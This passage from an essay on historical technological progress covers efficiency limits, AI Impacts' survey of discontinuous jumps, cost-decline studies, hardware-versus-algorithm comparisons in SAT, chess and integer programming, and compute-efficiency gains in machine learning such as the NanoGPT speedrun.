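|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine, fuel energy turned into work | 0.5% (1712) | 25% (early 1900s) | 50-fold | 34 years | Depends on steam temperature |
| Petrol engine, same measure | Under 5% (1886) | 30% (1950s) | Over 6-fold | About 26 years | Depends on combustion temperature |
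| All heat engines, same measure | 0.5% (1712) | Over 60% (combined cycle, 2010s) | Over 120-fold | About 43 years | Below 100% |
| Aircraft, kg·m per joule | 0.042 (1903) | 0.61 (1989) | 15-fold | 22 years | Unknown |
| Filament lamp, lumens per watt | 1.4 (1879) | 17.5 (1979) | 12-fold | 27 years | Depends on filament temperature |
| Electric lamp of any colour, lumens per watt | 1.4 (1879) | 183 (1979) | 130-fold | 14 years | 683 |
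| White electric lamp, lumens per watt | 1.4 (1879) | 303 (2014, laboratory) | Over 200-fold | 17 years | 250 to 370 |
| Silicon solar cell, sunlight turned into electricity | 6% (1954) | 27% (2020s) | 4.5-fold | About 32 years | 29.4% |
| Ammonia synthesis, gigajoules per tonne | 100 (1913) | 28 (about 2000) | 3.6-fold | 47 years | About 21 |

For measures with a physical limit, the larger gains were tens to hundreds-fold, and the smallest were less than fivefold. All took decades or centuries, with average doubling times between 14 and 47 years. Heat engines as a whole gained about 27 times as much as silicon cells, but took longer to double.

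The first silicon cell and the first ammonia plant each fell short of their limits by a factor of about five. Newcomen's engine fell short by a factor of about 40, and Edison's lamp by nearly 500, measured against the limit for green light. One plausible reason for the difference is how much theory the designers had. Bell's researchers understood semiconductors, and chemists had worked out how much ammonia each temperature and pressure could yield before anyone built a plant, although BASF still had to test thousands of catalysts. Newcomen had no theory of heat, and Edison worked two decades before Max Planck explained how hot bodies radiate. This pattern fits the prediction that prior knowledge lets designers skip the worst designs, but four cases on three different measures can't establish it.

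### Technologies missing from the table

The table includes only technologies that improved enough for people to keep measuring them. It leaves out electric lamps such as the Nernst lamp of 1897, which used a glowing rod of metal oxides, and the Moore lamp of 1895, a gas-filled tube up to 60 metres long. Both sold for a time before tungsten lamps and other rivals displaced them, and neither has a century of data. If the table included such designs, it would show many more small gains.

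A short record can also make a technology's potential look smaller than it is. Jonathan Hornblower built a two-cylinder steam engine in 1781, but it was no more efficient than Watt's. Arthur Woolf made the idea work with high-pressure steam in the 1810s, but single-cylinder Cornish engines soon overtook it, and Woolf gave it up after 1824. At that point, the two-cylinder engine would have looked like a technology that never improved much. According to Technics History, the shipbuilder John Elder revived it in the 1850s with help from the new science of heat and cut a steamship's coal use by 25%. The triple-expansion engine developed the same idea further.

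The table understates the efficiency gains if earlier attempts count as first working designs. It begins with Newcomen's commercial engine, though he had been experimenting for about a decade, and with Edison's practical lamp, though Humphry Davy had made platinum glow with an electric current in 1802. Nobody recorded the efficiency of these earlier attempts.

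## Surveys of jumps and improvement rates across technologies

An average doubling time can obscure a sudden jump, and a few engines and lamps are too small a sample to show how often jumps happen. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from building heights to explosive power. Its researchers wanted a baseline for judging whether AI might also advance abruptly.

### Converting a jump into years

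AI Impacts (2019) began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, collected through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for graphs with steep rises. The researchers left about fifty of these unexamined or unfinished. For each case they examined, they looked for measures with good historical data.

For each new record in a trend, they judged whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, then used its average rate to calculate how many years of progress the new gain represented. They subtracted the time since the last record, so this method finds no discontinuity when a century's worth of progress arrives at once after a century without improvement.

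The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a good example of a jump in performance. In 1909 the fastest liners averaged about 26 knots. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber at 106 knots, 80 knots faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the discontinuity at 351 years of progress at the previous rate, which implies that ship speeds had been rising by about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, an 80-knot gain would take about 361 years, and the discontinuity excludes the ten years that had passed since the last record.

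The result depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. Korzekwa estimates that the crossing speed of steamships doubled in about 50 years. If their speed had grown exponentially at that rate, the flight's fourfold gain would equal only about 100 years of progress, and the discontinuity would shrink to about 90 years. The shape of the trend matters even more for the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for the accelerating growth of warships.

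The researchers also assessed each jump, calling it robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. A jump in a sparse or erratic record may only mean that the earlier trend was unclear.

### The ten largest clear jumps

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a discontinuity of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred. AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them.

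| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress | First version of its kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Yes, the first colossal stone structure in Egypt |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | No, a much larger steamship |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Yes |
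| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Same measure | 1,335 | No |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | No, a larger gun |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | No, aeroplanes were 16 years old |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | No |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | First rocket with that range |
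| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | No, a later member of a new family |

These counts do not show how likely a jump is in an ordinary technology, because the researchers chose trends that looked discontinuous. Grace lists a more random sample as future work. Even in this sample, which favours jumps, large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

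Most of the ten events were not first working designs, and the Atlantic flight shows how a jump can come much later. The Wright Flyer of 1903 reached about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes could fly that far, they had been getting faster for sixteen years, so the first crossing raised the Atlantic speed record by all of that gain at once.

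The missile produced a jump in speed for a similar reason. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this. Steady progress can produce a jump when a technology first becomes good enough to be included in the comparison.

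Discontinuities were also more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. The 16 single-feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. AI Impacts classed six trends as closer to a product's overall performance, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Those six had only two discontinuities in total, neither of them large.

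A new technology can far exceed its predecessors on one measure and still perform poorly on others. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while a ship took a week or more. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, however, a ship was faster. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrel quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

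Nuclear weapons brought an enormous jump in explosive energy per kilogram but no clear jump in energy per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, or an average of $111,000 per ton with development costs included. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920 (all figures are in 2014 dollars). This comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

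The survey included two trends in AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012. Neither contained a discontinuity of ten years, although the image contest had only two years of earlier results to compare with.

### Poor first versions and what followed them

Korzekwa, who worked on this investigation, noticed that new devices and capabilities nearly always have little practical value at first. Besides the slow steamship and the failing cable, Korzekwa mentions Alcock and Brown's flight, which took the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

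Korzekwa's explanation is that builders improve the few features they need for a milestone and neglect the rest. Builders trying to get a bomber across the ocean, for example, concentrate on range and give up the ability to carry bombs. Keeping both would make the problem much harder, and a competitor would probably cross first. Theodore Maiman seems to have won the race to build a laser because other teams were working on designs that had more obvious practical value but were harder to get right. Builders also learn things from a crude version that help them design a practical one.

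In the search models, a first design is poor because it is an ordinary draw from all the designs that work. Another reason here is that the builders choose to make it poor in most respects. This choice also explains how the first cable could be a huge jump on one measure and nearly useless in practice.

The first nuclear weapon is Korzekwa's clearest counterexample. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret, with very scarce materials, so its scientists and engineers solved many practical problems before testing anything. Without those constraints, they would probably have built a test device useless as a weapon. A first version can therefore be good if its builders have enough money and a strong reason not to stop at a demonstration.

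Korzekwa also observes that progress often speeds up after a major advance. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic. Steamships doubled theirs in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. Telecommunications capacity, measured as bandwidth times distance, doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years after it. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in that trend, so progress can speed up without a jump.

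Explosives sped up the most. Their energy per unit of mass rose by only 20% in the century before 1945. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive at 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 and 5 million times by 1960, a gain of about 1,100-fold, or a doubling roughly every 18 months. Much of that gain came from the hydrogen bomb, which was not simply a refinement of the first design, because it releases energy by fusing light nuclei rather than splitting heavy ones.

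The size of such a change depends on how slow progress was before it, and two sources disagree about this for the brightest artificial light. Korzekwa's doubling times imply that it improved 20 times faster after the first laser than before 1945. Grace gives growth of about 0.5% a year before the 1940s and 90% a year over the next 65 years, which implies a doubling time about 130 times shorter.

Korzekwa suggests that progress was faster because a first version leaves many easy improvements undone, and because people learn more easily how to improve a technology once it is in use. Korzekwa doubts that these reasons can explain accelerations lasting many decades, such as those in steamships and telecommunications. Steam power may have sped up ocean crossings partly by speeding up the whole economy.

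A count by Grace gives some wider support for the link between advances and faster progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. It also comes from the same selected trends, and a jump can easily make the rate around it look different.

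### Progress before the famous advance

Major advances usually follow a period of rapid but less famous progress, according to Korzekwa. The argon flash, a light source driven by explosives, preceded the laser by almost twenty years. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling when penicillin arrived, and an earlier drug had been such an improvement that people called it the "magic bullet". AI Impacts found no discontinuity in syphilis deaths. For patients who took the drugs, penicillin seems to have been little more effective than the older one but far less unpleasant.

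In another example, Korzekwa dates the invention of the Haber process for making ammonia to 1920, after two other ways of fixing nitrogen from 1910 and 1912. That date is probably wrong, because the first commercial plant using the process opened in 1913. The example may still show several advances close together, but it is weak evidence that the lesser ones came first.

Experts also tend to disagree about what will work until someone succeeds. The engineers of the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and their dispute eventually led to the cable's failure. Scientists on the Manhattan Project gave widely different estimates of the bomb's power, and some expected it to fail entirely. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought the winning design would work. If these cases are typical, expert opinion shortly before an advance is a poor guide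 to how good the first version will be.

Korzekwa describes the explanations for these patterns as largely speculative. The cases came mostly from the search for discontinuities, which favoured famous advances with clear measures of progress. Korzekwa considers the claims about faster progress before and after an advance less robust than the claim that first versions are poor.

### How fast technologies improve

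Larger datasets exist, though they were not assembled to find jumps. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of unbroken cost and production data. They tested six formulas by using data up to a past date to forecast later costs. The experience curve gave the best forecasts, but a formula in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year did almost as well.

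Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear fall, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Among the remaining 53, costs fell by between about 1% a year, for gas cookers, and 57% a year, for DNA sequencing. At those rates, the cost of gas cookers halves in about 70 years and the cost of DNA sequencing in about ten months.

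Only five of the 53 technologies became at least 30% cheaper each year: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. None of the other 48 improved by more than about 11% a year. Most of those were chemicals, appliances and sources of energy.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, looked at performance rather than cost alone and found that a steady exponential trend fitted all 28 of their technological domains well. MIT News reports that optical and wireless communications, 3-D printing and magnetic resonance imaging were among the fastest to improve, and that batteries, wind turbines and combustion engines were among the slower.

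Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer an explanation for why performance improves exponentially and why measured rates range from 3% to 65% a year. In their model, inventors make new ideas by combining existing ones, so they produce new ideas faster as the stock of ideas grows. Rates differ partly because of interactions between parts, and partly because changing a dimension, such as the size of a transistor, affects performance more in some domains than in others.

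The widest survey estimates improvement rates rather than measuring them. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted almost all US patents into 1,757 domains and estimated each domain's rate from how central its patents were in the patent system. The estimates run from 1.9% to 288.8% a year, and more than 60% of them are below 12.5% (ITIF 2020). The fastest domains are mostly software. The top estimate is over four times the fastest measured rate that Basnet and Magee give, so it is an extrapolation well beyond the data.

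A technology's cost often falls faster than its physical efficiency improves. Ammonia became about 7% cheaper each year in Farmer and Lafond's data, a rate that halves the cost in about ten years. The energy efficiency of making ammonia took an average of 47 years to double.

### Whether steady rates count against an early burst

Nagy and colleagues found a strong tendency for technologies to improve at constant rates. If rates are constant, progress should be no faster just after a first version than decades later. But most of their records begin well after the first version, because they required at least ten years of data on both cost and production. The ammonia series that Farmer and Lafond used covers 13 years and comes from a book published in 1972, so it starts around 1960, nearly half a century after the first commercial plant.

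The records are also too short and erratic to reveal a modest early burst of improvement. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have more variable rates. For a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, their fitted relation implies that the yearly change typically varies by about 10 percentage points. Chance alone would then typically make the average rates for the first five years and the next five differ by about 6 points. Early progress would have to be at least twice as fast as later progress to stand out clearly.

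Solar cells have price data from near the beginning. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. They estimate that the price fell by an average of about 10% a year from 1980, or roughly 30-fold by 2013. It must therefore have fallen nearly 80-fold between 1956 and 1980, or about 17% a year. This is consistent with faster improvement early on, but the 1956 price was for a product with almost no market, and one technology is not enough to establish a rule.

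Jeffrey Funk studied the early years more directly in 13 science-based technologies, including organic transistors, quantum-dot displays and quantum computers. His article *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* in Issues in Science and Technology describes rapid improvement before commercial production, mostly from new materials and, for some kinds of computer chip, from smaller parts. Yet few such technologies had become successful products, which suggests that a technology can improve quickly after a demonstration and still be far from useful.

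Long records that span several designs are better evidence against an early burst. Korzekwa calls computer hardware an obvious counterexample, because its progress stayed remarkably smooth through major changes in the underlying technology. But a smooth overall trend does not rule out a burst within each design. If each new design starts near the level of the old one, improves quickly and then slows until another replaces it, the best available performance can rise at a nearly constant rate. Magee and colleagues suggest that steady exponential trends best describe records that combine several designs, while experience curves may be more relevant to a single design in one factory.

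Constant rates don't always last, either. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology improved at an accelerating rate over long periods, and Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their cost trends, though not enough to make forecasting useless. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) gathers eleven series with 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many of which lasted decades. AI Impacts picked out these periods by eye, and some of the series come from the search for discontinuities. But they are enough to show that a fast rate in the years after a first version can't simply be projected forward until the technology reaches its limit.

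## Old and new algorithms run on the same computer

Records for engines and solar cells combine the effects of better designs, better materials, bigger factories and cheaper inputs. Software allows a cleaner test because old programs can often still run. Running an old program on a new computer measures what better hardware would have achieved alone, and running a new program on an old computer does the same for better software.

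Suppose an old program needs 1,000 seconds for a task on an old computer and 50 seconds on a new one. The new hardware is 20 times faster. If a new program needs one second on the new computer, better software has made the task another 50 times faster, for a total speedup of 1,000 times. The factors multiply this neatly only if the new program benefits from the new computer as much as the old one did.

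### The SAT time leap

SAT, short for Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a list. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran all six on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. These are the average numbers solved:

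| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did somewhat better than old software on the new one. But if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers finishes it, both combinations solve 124 problems.

The new computer alone raised the number of solved problems by 27 and the new software alone raised it by 41, but together they raised it by 138. About half of the gain came from the combination, so there is no single correct way to divide it between hardware and software. Part of this combined effect may come from counting solved problems instead of measuring speed, because a further speed-up can bring many problems under the time limit at once. But some solvers clearly suited one machine better than the other. The winner of a 2019 solver competition solved only 77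 problems on the old computer, 29 fewer than a solver from 2016. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

### Chess

Chess programs can be compared by Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850. Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips, each of which could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, or about a billion in total if all ran at full speed (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*).

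In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. Hippke used Stockfish 8, a leading program without a neural network, and simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions it could search. Hippke rated the program at each speed using ten thousand games against slower versions of itself and older programs, then used published benchmarks to match the speeds to real processors. Stockfish's rating fell from about 3,400 on modern hardware to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second, close to the roughly 70 million of a 486 desktop processor from 1994.

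The gap between Stockfish and the programs of the day was at most slightly more than ten years, or 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of compute. Hippke calls this a hardware overhang, although it is closer to a software overhang.

A 2021 rerun, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured Stockfish speeds and moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached Kasparov's level only in about 2006, so the gap was still roughly ten years. However, the rerun's figures suggest the date could be earlier. Stockfish had a rating of 2,977 when it searched 136,500 positions per move. A 1995 Pentium could search that many in 22 seconds, and tournament games allow about three minutes per move. On the other hand, the tests gave Stockfish more memory than very old machines had.

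The result was weaker for Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network. It reached about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, a level that Stockfish 8 reached with about half the compute. Larger networks may not run on such machines. Training a network also takes orders of magnitude more compute than playing with it, so people in the 1990s may not have been able to train a network that their computers could run.

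Hippke also tested the reverse, an old program with extra compute. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13 from 2021 in fast games of 30 seconds or less. Good desktop processors had become about eight times faster in those years. In *The future of computer chess*, forum user syzygy (2025) reports that the 2005 program Fruit 2.1 "got crushed" in a match against a 2020 version of Stockfish on the same hardware, despite having 1,000 times as much time.

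That suggests a software gain of more than 3 OOMs in 15 years, well above what Hippke found at Kasparov's level. Diminishing returns to search may explain the difference. In Hippke's rerun, halving Stockfish's search from 17.5 million positions per move lowered its rating by 14 Elo points, but halving it from 8,500 lowered it by 335. At the top of this range, an old program needs about eight times the compute to gain 60 points. A 60-point software improvement is therefore equivalent to a much larger increase in compute for a strong program than for a weak one, so the measured gain depends on the level of play used for the comparison.

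None of these tests fully separates the invention of software from hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raises the possibility that some new software is better mainly because it suits bigger machines. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that faster computers let researchers explore ideas they couldn't before. A modern program may run well on a 1994 computer even if nobody could have developed it on one. Stockfish's developers, for example, test each change by playing thousands of fast games.

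### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, such as how much each factory can make. In integer programming, some quantities, such as the number of aircraft on a route, must be whole numbers, which makes problems much harder to solve.

Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a production plan with 401,640 constraints. On the same computer, the 1988 version of the solver CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version took 59 seconds. Software improvements made the solver 43,500 times faster in 15 years, doubling its speed about once a year. Bixby adds that linear programming progressed little after 2004.

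Bixby reports that integer programming software became 29,530 times faster between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, and that its successor Gurobi was another 43 times faster by 2017, for a total gain of about 1.3 million-fold. By this estimate, current software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a current computer, which implies that hardware improved by a factor of about 4,300. Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby ran the company that makes Gurobi, so he had an incentive to show large gains.

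The method matters at least as much as the incentive. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the same 1991 and 2007 versions, which found an average speed-up of only 68-fold. The 1991 version solved just 15% of the problems within the 30,000-second limit. The comparison counted each failure as 30,000 seconds, which hides most of the gain on a problem that would have taken years. Bixby's much larger figure comes from multiplying the gains between successive versions.

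Koch and colleagues ran their own comparison, using the fastest available solver for each problem. They timed unchanged software on a Pentium III and a modern processor, and found that hardware had become about 20 times faster in 20 years. Better algorithms gave a further speedup of about 9 times for linear programming and 50 times for integer programming. The integer programming figure covers only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day on a modern computer. The old solvers could not finish 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection. The new solvers solved those 149 in an average of 104 seconds.

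Koch and colleagues refused to combine the two results, because the total would depend on arbitrary choices. For example, the gain on the whole collection is 37-fold with a one-hour limit, but 8,125-fold with a 24-hour limit and a heavy penalty for failures. They also warn that developers tune their solvers on these collections, so the measured gains may overstate progress on other problems.

### A survey of 113 kinds of problem

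Researchers tend to measure progress where it has been fast. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by taking their problems from 57 textbooks. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each made up of exact algorithms for a single problem, and traced every reduction in how fast the number of steps grows with input size.

Sorting shows why size matters. A simple method compares every item with every other, so the number of steps grows as *n*² for *n* items. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges them, which takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps. Ignoring constant factors, as Sherry and Thompson do, the gains are:

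| Items | Steps at *n*² | Steps at *n* log₂ *n* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000-fold |

On a computer that runs a billion steps a second, the simple method sorts the short list in a thousandth of a second, so few users would notice that merge sort is faster. The simple method takes 17 minutes to sort the long list, while merge sort takes a fiftieth of a second.

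The survey found the same dependence on size across 110 families:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because the first algorithm took exponentially many steps and a later one did not. For those problems, the first algorithm was too slow for all but tiny inputs.

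These figures leave out several kinds of progress. Sherry and Thompson look at the worst case and count a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement. No known algorithm for SAT or integer programming avoids exponential growth in the worst case, so the figures would hardly reflect the large gains in practical solvers.

The survey also leaves out speedups from better code for the same algorithm. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer describes making a simulation about 100 times faster in three days, mostly by rewriting it in C. The essay also describes a translation program in a widely used software library that checked every pair of words against every sentence. Reordering its loops cut the work from 90 trillion operations to 10 million. These are anecdotes from someone who went looking for slow code, but they show that even published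 software can be far from optimal.

### Problems with a known optimum

If a family of algorithms never improved, the first one may have been the best possible, or researchers may have failed to find a better one. A proved lower bound on the number of steps any algorithm needs can settle which is true. For some problems, it also shows exactly how far the first algorithm was from optimal.

One such problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. According to Sherry and Thompson, Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with an algorithm that took *n*³ steps. Others reduced this to *n* by 1982, which is optimal apart from a constant factor because any unread number could change the answer. The first algorithm therefore took *n*² times as many steps as necessary, a factor of a million for 1,000 numbers and a trillion for a million numbers.

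Sorting methods can be measured even more precisely, against a proven minimum. Each comparison of two items has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orderings. A list of *n* items has *n*! possible orderings (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so any method that sorts by comparing items needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case. For 1,000 items, the minimum is about 8,530. Comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, about 59 times the minimum, while merge sort takes at most 8,977, about 5% more than the minimum.

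Such a bound, like the limit for a simple silicon cell, applies only under its assumptions. Counting sort, for example, uses the values of the items instead of comparing them, and takes about 4*n* steps if the values are whole numbers in a small enough range. The mathematical optimum can also be better than anything achievable in practice. The theoretically fastest methods for multiplying matrices have such large constant factors that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them.

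For SAT and integer programming, nobody has proved a lower bound anywhere near the performance of the best solvers, so we can measure how much the solvers have improved but don't know how far they are from optimal.

### Software's share of progress

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collects records for SAT, board games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (including integer programming) and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and the evidence was consistent with hardware providing half of that.

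Some records could not be divided this way. The largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but people also spent far more computing time on the later records. In machine learning, accuracy gains were shrinking in percentage points, but that measure makes progress near 100% look slow.

Grace warns that people often choose examples because progress was fast. In SAT competitions, which set their problems in advance, performance rose by only 5 to 15% a year, while collections that researchers put together afterwards showed much faster gains. One report credited algorithms with a ten-million-fold gain in simulating magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, and hardware with a thousand-fold gain, but it was arguing for more spending on simulation.

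*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes a larger share of progress to hardware. It puts computing power's share at 49 to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It measures improvement by results, such as playing strength, and finds that steady gains in results required exponential growth in computing power. Its percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the speed-ups Koch and colleagues measured.

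### Large steps and small ones

Computer hardware improved fairly smoothly, but the algorithms in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved in rare, large steps. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. For the largest-sum problem, three improvements sped up the solution by factors of a million, 50,000 and 20 on a list of a million numbers.

Some solver progress also came from large steps. In the late 1990s, SAT solvers began to work out the cause of each contradiction they reached and add a condition that ruled it out. Fichte and colleagues compared the older and newer methods using programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the same style. On the 2019 computer, the older method solved 4 of the 200 problems and the newer one solved 98. Simplifying the problems first raised these totals to 45 and 104, so simplification can provide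 part of the newer method's advantage.

A large improvement does not always need a new discovery. Bixby attributes a jump in integer programming performance in 1998 to developers using methods that mathematicians had published over the previous four decades. Until then, developers of commercial solvers had mostly ignored these methods.

Averages over many problems hide such steps. Grace reproduces João Marques-Silva's times for one SAT problem, which took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. No solver tested in 2008 could solve another problem in the same collection. Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast progress, and some of the gain may come from hardware. But Koch and colleagues describe a similar pattern in integer programming: a better algorithm first makes a problem solvable, then both software and hardware reduce the solving time, and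 once the problem is easy, any further gain comes mostly from hardware. Different problems become solvable in different years, so their average can rise smoothly.

Chess programs now improve mostly in small steps. Stockfish's developers report, for example, that version 17.1 gained at most 20 Elo points over its predecessor. But Grace found one large jump in 2008, when a new version of Rybka took the lead, and little progress over the next five years. In integer programming, Koch and colleagues report that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than earlier ideas did, although every release still brings significant gains.

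## Controlled training experiments in machine learning

A solver for integer programs can stop once it proves that no better solution exists. Training a language model has no such end point, because more compute can nearly always improve the model a little. Researchers therefore measure progress by choosing a level of performance, holding some conditions fixed, and recording how much compute, time or money it takes to reach that level. Most of these experiments measure downward gains.

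### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown applied this method to image classifiers in 2020. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, which in 2012 had the right label among its five guesses for 79.1% of test images. They retrained later classifiers, mostly from public code, and measured the compute each one needed to match it. OpenAI lists the successive records in teraflop/s-days, a unit of about 8.6 × 10^16 operations:

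| Classifier | Date | Compute | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.4-fold |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 2.5-fold |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 1.9-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 1.3-fold |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 0.069 | 1.7-fold |

The total gain was 44-fold in seven years, a doubling about every 15 months. Gains in other tasks were faster, though over shorter periods. In translation, a transformer beat a three-year-old LSTM system with 61 times less compute. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had beaten the world champions, and a retrained version surpassed it three months later with a fifth of the compute.

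OpenAI warns that a few results on a few tasks may not be typical. The figures also cover only the final training run, so they leave out the compute used by the automated searches that produced some of the designs.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), provides a much more detailed record. Programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Training must continue until the model's loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and a loss of 3.28 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 4%.

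Entrants must use the same stream of text but can change almost everything else. They must also repeat the run enough times to show that the result is unlikely to be luck.

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, so speed doubled about every four and a half months on average. The pace slowed sharply. The first 21 records took eight months and made training 15 times faster, while the next 56 took about fourteen months and roughly doubled the speed again.

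These were the five largest steps among the first 21 records:

| Time before and after, in minutes | Speed-up | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47-fold | Several changes to the network's layers and starting weights |
| 45 to 31.4 | 1.43-fold | A better learning rate and a newer way to encode word positions |
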